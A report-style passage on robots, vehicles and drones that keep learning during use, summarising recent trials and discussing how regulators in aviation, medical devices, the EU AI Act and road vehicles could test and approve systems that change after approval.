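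A pilot on the ground flew the aircraft to the test altitude with the normal settings, then switched on the destabilising feedback, the learning autopilot and a series of small test inputs to help identify the aircraft's dynamics. The aircraft rocked a few times with large tracking errors, then navigated as expected, and did much the same on a second attempt. When the pilot flew the destabilised aircraft by remote control, the first attempt produced large roll oscillations. The second went better, but the pilot still found the aircraft difficult to fly.

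The results are encouraging, but two attempts each are too few to show much about reliability. The aircraft was also high enough to recover from its early errors as it learned. It would have much less room to recover if a failure happened just after take-off.

DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests, with a human pilot aboard who can switch between human and AI control (Military Embedded Systems, *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*). DARPA presents these flights as progress in AI control and in the equipment for developing it, not as a test of learning during flight.

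### Off-road vehicles

An off-road vehicle can label its own training images. A camera records the ground ahead, and when the vehicle drives over that ground, its sensors measure how much it shakes or slips. Software matches the measurement to the earlier image, and a network learns to predict from appearance how hard new ground will be to cross. This is called self-supervised learning because no person labels the images. *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes versions that use vertical acceleration or mechanical sensors.

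The vehicle collects labels only for ground it has crossed, so it has none for a ditch that would trap it. One remedy is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild data from safe ground. The software treats anything the network rebuilds badly as dangerous. But the same paper warns that an autoencoder can generalise too well and rebuild impassable ground accurately. The planner would then rate that ground as easy to cross and might steer the vehicle into it.

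A label learned by one vehicle can be wrong for another. *FLINT* (2026) gives the example of a robot that crushes brush and labels it passable. A smaller robot that receives the label may get stuck. The paper tested a wheeled Husky robot with a single camera in forest and on gravel, and found that predictions improved when the software extended the label from the strip the robot had driven to the rest of the same surface. Extending the label would also spread any mistake in it over a wider area.

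Ground that looks the same can also behave differently. *MAGIC-VFM* tested this in simulation, using the example of deep sand that resembles shallow sand. The controller's coefficients had to change more than usual, but its total error stayed lower than without terrain images. The controller starts with an estimate based on camera images and can correct it once the vehicle starts to slip, but that is too late if the first metre of deep sand traps the vehicle.

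Some systems update the vision network during the drive. *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments* (2026) notes that simple online updates cause catastrophic forgetting, so its system replays a small, varied store of past data. By contrast, *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) uses the Perseverance rover's driving logs from hundreds of Martian days to link images with motion and slip. This learning happens after the drive, not on the rover.

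### Legged robots

The four-legged robot in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) estimates changes to its own body as it walks, including its payload and the range of its joints, and its policy uses these estimates. With a 5 kg load or severely restricted joints, the robot failed early without adaptation. Adaptation kept it stable for longer and let it travel farther with less drift. The researchers also ran tests in which they added the load or restricted a leg mid-walk.

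Larger changes may require retraining. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) collected about 30 minutes of data per task from a real robot, used it to update a learned model of the robot's dynamics, and then retrained the policy inside that model. The original policy failed all five trials with a 15 kg payload and all five on an oiled plastic sheet. The retrained policy succeeded in four of five trials with the payload and all five on the sheet. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but five trials are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With four successes in five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99%.

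In *SHOES* (2026), researchers put shoes on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The shoes made it worse at following commands, especially commands to walk backwards. The researchers kept the policy's original network and trained only small added modules on the robot itself, using a program that chose targets within the available space. The training recovered much of the robot's barefoot accuracy.

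### Robot arms

Many recent trials on robot arms start with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers first train it on human demonstrations, then improve it by reinforcement learning on real robots.

*π∗0.6* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, alternates between collecting data and retraining. A robot attempts a task such as making espresso, and a person sometimes takes over to correct it. A second network learns to estimate how far each moment is from success, and the software uses these estimates to label actions as good or bad. The policy trains on all the data and their labels, and when the robot is in use, the software sets the label to "good". Human corrections always receive that label, which assumes the person is right.

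Each round of training starts again from the original pretrained weights because the researchers found this helped to avoid drift. They report that on some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the pause between rounds also lets developers test a new policy before relying on it.

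Practice on a long task is more efficient when it concentrates on the weakest steps. Suppose two steps each succeed 95% of the time and a third succeeds 30%, so the whole task succeeds 27% of the time. Perfecting the two good steps raises that only to 30%, while raising the weak step to 80% gives 72%. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PARTS, a system that applies this principle by freezing the pretrained model and training a small correction for each weak step.

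The researchers tested each task 20 times. After 29 minutes of practice, a one-armed robot's success at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95%. After 17 minutes, a two-armed robot sorted 82% of its LEGO bricks in time, up from 54%. Its success at putting earbuds in their case quadrupled, apparently from about 10% to 40%. The paper gives only a combined "complete-task" figure for the two-armed robot, which rose from 32% to 61% and seems to average earbud success with the share of bricks sorted.

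The practice times exclude resets and pauses for training, so the full sessions took longer than these times. People also had to identify the weak steps, define success for each one and reset objects that the robot could not reset itself. For the earbuds, a person checked the automatic success labels, because an earbud in its slot looks much like one lying on the case.

Su and colleagues gave three other methods the same practice time. One, which keeps updating the pretrained model, ended up worse than the model it started from and sometimes became worse at unplugging the cable, which the original model did reliably. This supports freezing the model, although they ran that method without the human corrections its developers use. Another was RL tokens, which Physical Intelligence describes as learning precise tasks from minutes or hours of real experience. On average, it did not significantly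 improve performance in these tests, but they used a reimplementation because no official code was available.

Resetting objects takes a lot of human time. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore let the robot choose its next task according to where the objects ended up. If a cube is already in a bowl, the robot can practise taking it out. Their system, FIND, more often picks tasks with low recent success, and a vision-language model compares images from before and after each attempt to judge whether it succeeded. Over eight tasks, success rose from 55% to 71.9%.

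In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and people restored the scene 30 times. They had to step in every 12 minutes on average, so nobody could leave the robot alone overnight. A wrong judgement by the vision-language model would affect both what the policy learns and what it practises next. Fang and colleagues had people assess the before-and-after success rates independently, so such errors did not inflate the reported gain.

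The number of interventions also understates the work of supervision. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the share of movements under human control fell from 15–20% early in training to 0–3% near the end, but one operator supervised every run. Someone has to watch, since an arm in training can get stuck oscillating around one position, move away from its target because of a wrong value estimate, or hit an obstacle (*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *UniIntervene* (2026) automates part of this job. On five tasks it needed 57% fewer human interventions than HIL-SERL, an established method that relies on human corrections, and raised average success by 8.6%.

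Companies also claim that robots already learn in commercial use. In *KinetIQ Ascend*, Humanoid claims that it runs reinforcement learning around the clock on production tasks and can see a path to its reliability target, which implies that it has not yet reached the target. Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* reports that workers correct the company's robots on the spot, but gives no success rates.

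### Fleets

Robots that share one policy can benefit from each other's experience. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trained a shared policy with up to 96 robots. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of data from just before the end and searches for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot. It then gives the actions from those successful attempts' matching moments more weight in training. Operators label each attempt as a success or failure and reset the objects, but after the initial training they do not demonstrate or correct any movements.

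This study ran the strongest test in this section, with 120 trials per task on two robots that had supplied no training data. Success rates on the five tasks ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. For packaging a phone, successes rose from 95 to 118 out of 120. Larger fleets generally did better, but they also had more data, because every robot collected data for the same length of time. A smaller fleet might do as well if it collected data for longer.

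Faults occurred about every 22 minutes across the 96 robots, or roughly once every 35 hours per robot, and took up 1.3% of total robot time. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average success rate, 95%, for 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks.

In fleet learning, central computers update the policy while the robots work and send it to every robot. A robot with a worn gripper therefore gets a policy based on the whole fleet's data, which may not suit it, and a bad update reaches every robot. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) warns that a retrained policy can be worse than the one in use. Its system, for a robot that learns while doing its assigned work, tests each new version on the skills it was meant to improve, on whole tasks and on older skills before adopting it.

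### Adversaries, long use and bystanders

DARPA lists physical attacks among the reasons for its programme, but Aurora's demonstration used only wind, water and a failed thruster. At Sandia, the organisers hid a fault from the controller but did not forge its sensor readings. The fleet system copies actions from attempts that operators mark as successful, so an operator could easily spread bad actions to all 96 robots by marking failures as successes.

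The trials are also short compared with a machine's working life. PARTS practised for under half an hour on two of its tasks, and the reported run of FIND lasted six hours. Parameter drift, loss of plasticity and wear can take far longer to appear.

The results largely omit harm to bystanders. A success rate counts finished tasks, so an arm that bumps into someone while folding a shirt still scores a success. Even if researchers recorded injuries, 120 attempts without one would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5% per attempt. At that rate, a robot that folded 100 shirts a day would hurt someone two or three times a day.

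## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and approved?

The 2.5% limit for 120 harmless attempts comes from the statistical rule of three. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this probability is at least 5% is about 3/n, so after 300 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

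The rule assumes that every run tests the same system. Suppose a delivery robot makes 300 test runs a day and updates its policy every night. Tests of the current version alone cannot show that its failure rate is below 1%, however long testing continues. A robot that updates 50 times a second changes version during every run.

### Evidence from earlier versions

Tests of earlier versions are still useful evidence if the operator knows how much worse an update can make the robot. Suppose that no nightly update can raise the failure rate by more than 0.01 percentage points. If the robot completes 4,200 runs in two weeks without a failure, its average failure rate over that time was below about 0.07%. The current version can exceed this average by at most 0.065 points, so its rate is below 0.14%. Including older runs would raise this bound, because the allowance for updates would grow faster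 than the extra runs would lower the bound on the average. The 0.01 figure is hard to justify, because limiting how far the weights can move does not by itself limit how often the robot fails.

The numbers are far more demanding for road vehicles. The 2022 text of the EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March. By the rule of three, showing that rate takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. If the manufacturer changed the software every month, each version would complete only 720,000 hours, enough to show only that the death rate is below about 42 times the target. In practice, manufacturers have to use other measures and methods, which the 2022 text allows.

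Near misses are one alternative, because they are more common than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission presentation that used driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is useful for monitoring, but it isn't enough to convert a count of near misses into a death rate. An update could also change how often a near miss becomes a crash.

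### A simple controller in reserve

If testing cannot show that the learner is safe, engineers can try to make safety depend on a simpler controller that they have verified. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine while the simple one stands by. A monitor checks the machine's state at every step and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. Engineers call this approach run-time assurance, and the standards body ASTM has published a practice for using it on aircraft, F3269. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, which replace single actions, Simplex replaces the whole controller until the machine is well inside its limits again.

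In the one-number system, a is between 0.5 and 1.5, disturbances are at most 0.1 and the motor limit is 0.5. Full braking can keep the machine safe only from states up to 0.8, so the monitor must keep the state from passing 0.8, although the safety limit is 1. At a state of 0.6, the learner's action u could lead to a state as high as 1 + u. If the learner proposes u = 0, the next state could pass 0.8, so the monitor switches to the simple controller, which brakes and brings the state to 0.5 at most.

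The great attraction of Simplex is that this argument holds however often the learner changes. But the simple controller is itself a frozen program, verified for a particular machine. It can fail if the machine is damaged, which is a situation that might have justified a learner in the first place. If damage raises a to 1.8, full braking against a steady disturbance of 0.1 takes the state from 0.6 to 0.68, then 0.82, then 1.08.

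The monitor also relies on its sensors, so a forged reading can keep it from switching. It checks only the limits it was given, so it does nothing about a car that stays in its lane but brakes erratically. FALCON, the boat controller, is supposed to recalculate its limits as conditions change. That could deal with damage, but the limits would then be learned and would also need to be verified.

### Limits on what an update may change

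An update gate is a set of conditions that a new version must meet before the machine uses it. The simplest condition restricts which parameters can change and how far. This limit must apply to the total change since the approved version, because a gain allowed to rise by 1% a day can grow 38-fold in a year.

If a system adapts only a few parameters, engineers can check their whole permitted range. Neural-Fly adapts 12 coefficients. If each has an upper and a lower limit, there are 4,096 combinations of limits, and a computer can test them all. When the quantity under test is linear in the coefficients, its worst value lies at one of those combinations. The drone that adapted 100 network parameters to a heavier payload would have about 10³⁰ combinations, which is too many to test, and its worst behaviour might not occur at any of them. Even a complete check of fixed settings can miss instability,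 because a machine with two or more state variables can be stable at every permitted setting but unstable when the learner moves quickly between them.

A gate can also require each version to pass a set of tests. This catches large mistakes, but a system that keeps proposing updates gives faulty versions many chances to pass by luck. If each faulty version independently has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is over 99%. Some faults also don't show up in the tests at all, like the deleted safeguards in *Masked Erosion*, where a second safeguard hid the loss.

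### Trying an update in parallel

In a parallel trial, the new version receives the same sensor data as the approved one and calculates what it would do, but only the approved version controls the machine. Engineers then compare the outputs of the two versions. This works well for a network that predicts where pedestrians will go, because engineers can check both sets of predictions against what the pedestrians did.

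For a controller, such a trial can be badly misleading. In the one-number system with a = 1.2, this time without a motor limit, an approved controller that cancels the carry-over exactly keeps the state within the disturbance limit of 0.1. If the new version wrongly estimates a as 2.4, its commands during the trial differ from the approved ones by at most 0.12, which looks minor. Once it takes control, it multiplies the error by −1.2 at each step. An error of 0.1 then passes the safety limit of 1 after 13 steps, about a quarter of a second at 50 steps a second.

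The trial missed this fault because the approved controller kept the machine in states where the two versions agree. In a parallel trial, the new version doesn't control the machine, so it never has to respond to the results of its own actions. Engineers can look for such faults in simulation or on a few supervised machines, where the new version is in control.

### Rolling back

Rollback means restoring an earlier version when the new one does badly. Suppose an update raises the delivery robot's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 runs to 1 in 100. An operator who rolls back after three failures in a day would have a 58% chance of catching the change on the first day and would get a false alarm about once every nine months. But the robot has to fail three times before the operator acts, which is acceptable when the failures are late parcels but not when they are collisions.

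The operator also has to know which version to restore. If an attacker has been poisoning the learner slowly for a month, last week's copy is corrupt too. If the machine itself has changed, the old version may be more dangerous than the current one because it no longer fits the machine.

### Aviation rules

A concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, gives guidance for two levels of machine learning: assistance to people and teamwork between people and AI. Its methods apply to models trained offline and frozen before approval, so it offers no route for approving online learning.

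EASA has since begun to turn this guidance into formal rules. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend the framework to reinforcement learning and generative AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the different areas of aviation. Adding reinforcement learning would not by itself permit learning in the air, because these categories don't specify when a model learns. An airline could use a policy trained by reinforcement learning and frozen before its first flight.

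In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA lists performance monitoring and configuration control among the elements of AI assurance. Configuration control means keeping track of which version is in use, which is routine for software that changes twice a year. For a system that keeps learning, either the whole learned state has to count as part of the configuration, or the approval has to cover every state the system is allowed to reach.

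### Medical-device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the second approach for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need a new application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

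Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan, taken from the earlier version of the guidance. The manufacturer describes the planned modifications, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their impact. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically and changes that differ between hospitals, so the guidance does not exclude learning in use.

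However, the manufacturer has to say in advance how it will validate each kind of change. This requirement suits a scanner whose maker retrains it every few months on new images and tests it on a held-out set. It is much harder to meet for a device that updates after every patient, because there may be no time for a validation step and no correct diagnosis to compare with. Local changes also bring back the testing problem, since 100 hospitals with 100 different versions cannot simply pool their results.

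### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. Under Article 15, their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The same article requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

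Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Broadly, this is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

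This is close to the FDA's approach, and it also leaves open how precise the description must be. A provider could plausibly describe 12 coefficients, their limits and the rule that updates them. A description such as "the network will adapt to local conditions" would cover almost any change, including harmful ones.

None of these duties apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cars and aircraft mostly remain under their own laws, so the Act's articles on learning do not apply to them directly.

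### Road-vehicle rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for driverless systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is not yet law. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

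The other text, a global technical regulation, requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system and to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must also document a safety case, and monitoring continues after the vehicles are on the road. OpenAI has proposed the same kind of safety argument for training runs. Monitoring matters most for a system that changes, because it is the only one of these checks that applies to the version currently in use.

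Vehicle regulators have argued for years about systems that learn in use. In 2022 the carmakers' association OICA agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects what regulators approved, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The following year an expert from the International Telecommunication Union advised a UN group to consider a general ban on online learning in vehicles, and OICA named poisoned data as a major issue, according to session reports on GlobalAutoRegs. A draft resolution from late 2023 took a middle position. It would require renewed certification before updates to AI software could significantly modify certified functions, according to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

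In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a looser approach, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators would examine how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes, instead of re-approving each model update. This would let companies correct faults faster. But a well-run company can still release a bad update, and an audit of its procedures would not measure how often the new version crashes.

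After a crash, investigators need to know what software was driving. The EU's 2022 text requires the software version to be identifiable for every recorded event, and recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. A version number is enough to identify a frozen program, but for a system that keeps learning, the record would also need the learned values. Saving twelve coefficients (about 48 bytes) 2,500 times would take 120 kilobytes, while saving a network's ten million changing weights as often would take around 100 gigabytes.

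### Frozen versions and bounded learners

The first argument for certifying only frozen versions is based on the rule of three. Every test of a frozen version adds to the evidence about the system that people will use. Learning can also do harm that freezing would avoid. Adaptation left the network at hospital 5 unable to find any tumours, and in the drift example a long test with no failures would have missed the coming instability.

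However, freezing the program does not keep the rest of the machine from changing. Tests of an intact drone provide little evidence of how the same program will perform with a broken propeller, so the approval loses much of its basis when the propeller breaks. In the flights with damaged propellers, adaptation sharply reduced one drone's tracking error, and another drone crashed without adaptation. These were small trials run by the systems' own developers, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

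Whether a learner is safer overall depends on how often damage occurs and how much harm learning does the rest of the time. Suppose damage occurs on one flight in 1,000, and a damaged drone crashes half the time with a frozen controller but only 5% of the time with a learner. The learner then prevents 45 crashes in every 100,000 flights, so it is safer overall only if it causes fewer than 45 extra crashes in the undamaged flights. Showing this by the rule of three takes about 6,700 ordinary flights without a crash, far more than any published trial included.

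Those flights would count as tests of one system if the learner returned to its approved starting values before each take-off, because each flight would then be a fresh run of the same fixed update rule. The controllers that kept damaged drones in the air could be reset this way, since they relearn what they need within seconds. If a learner carries its changes from one flight to the next, an independent run lasts a drone's whole working life, so 300 runs would require operating 300 drones until they wore out.
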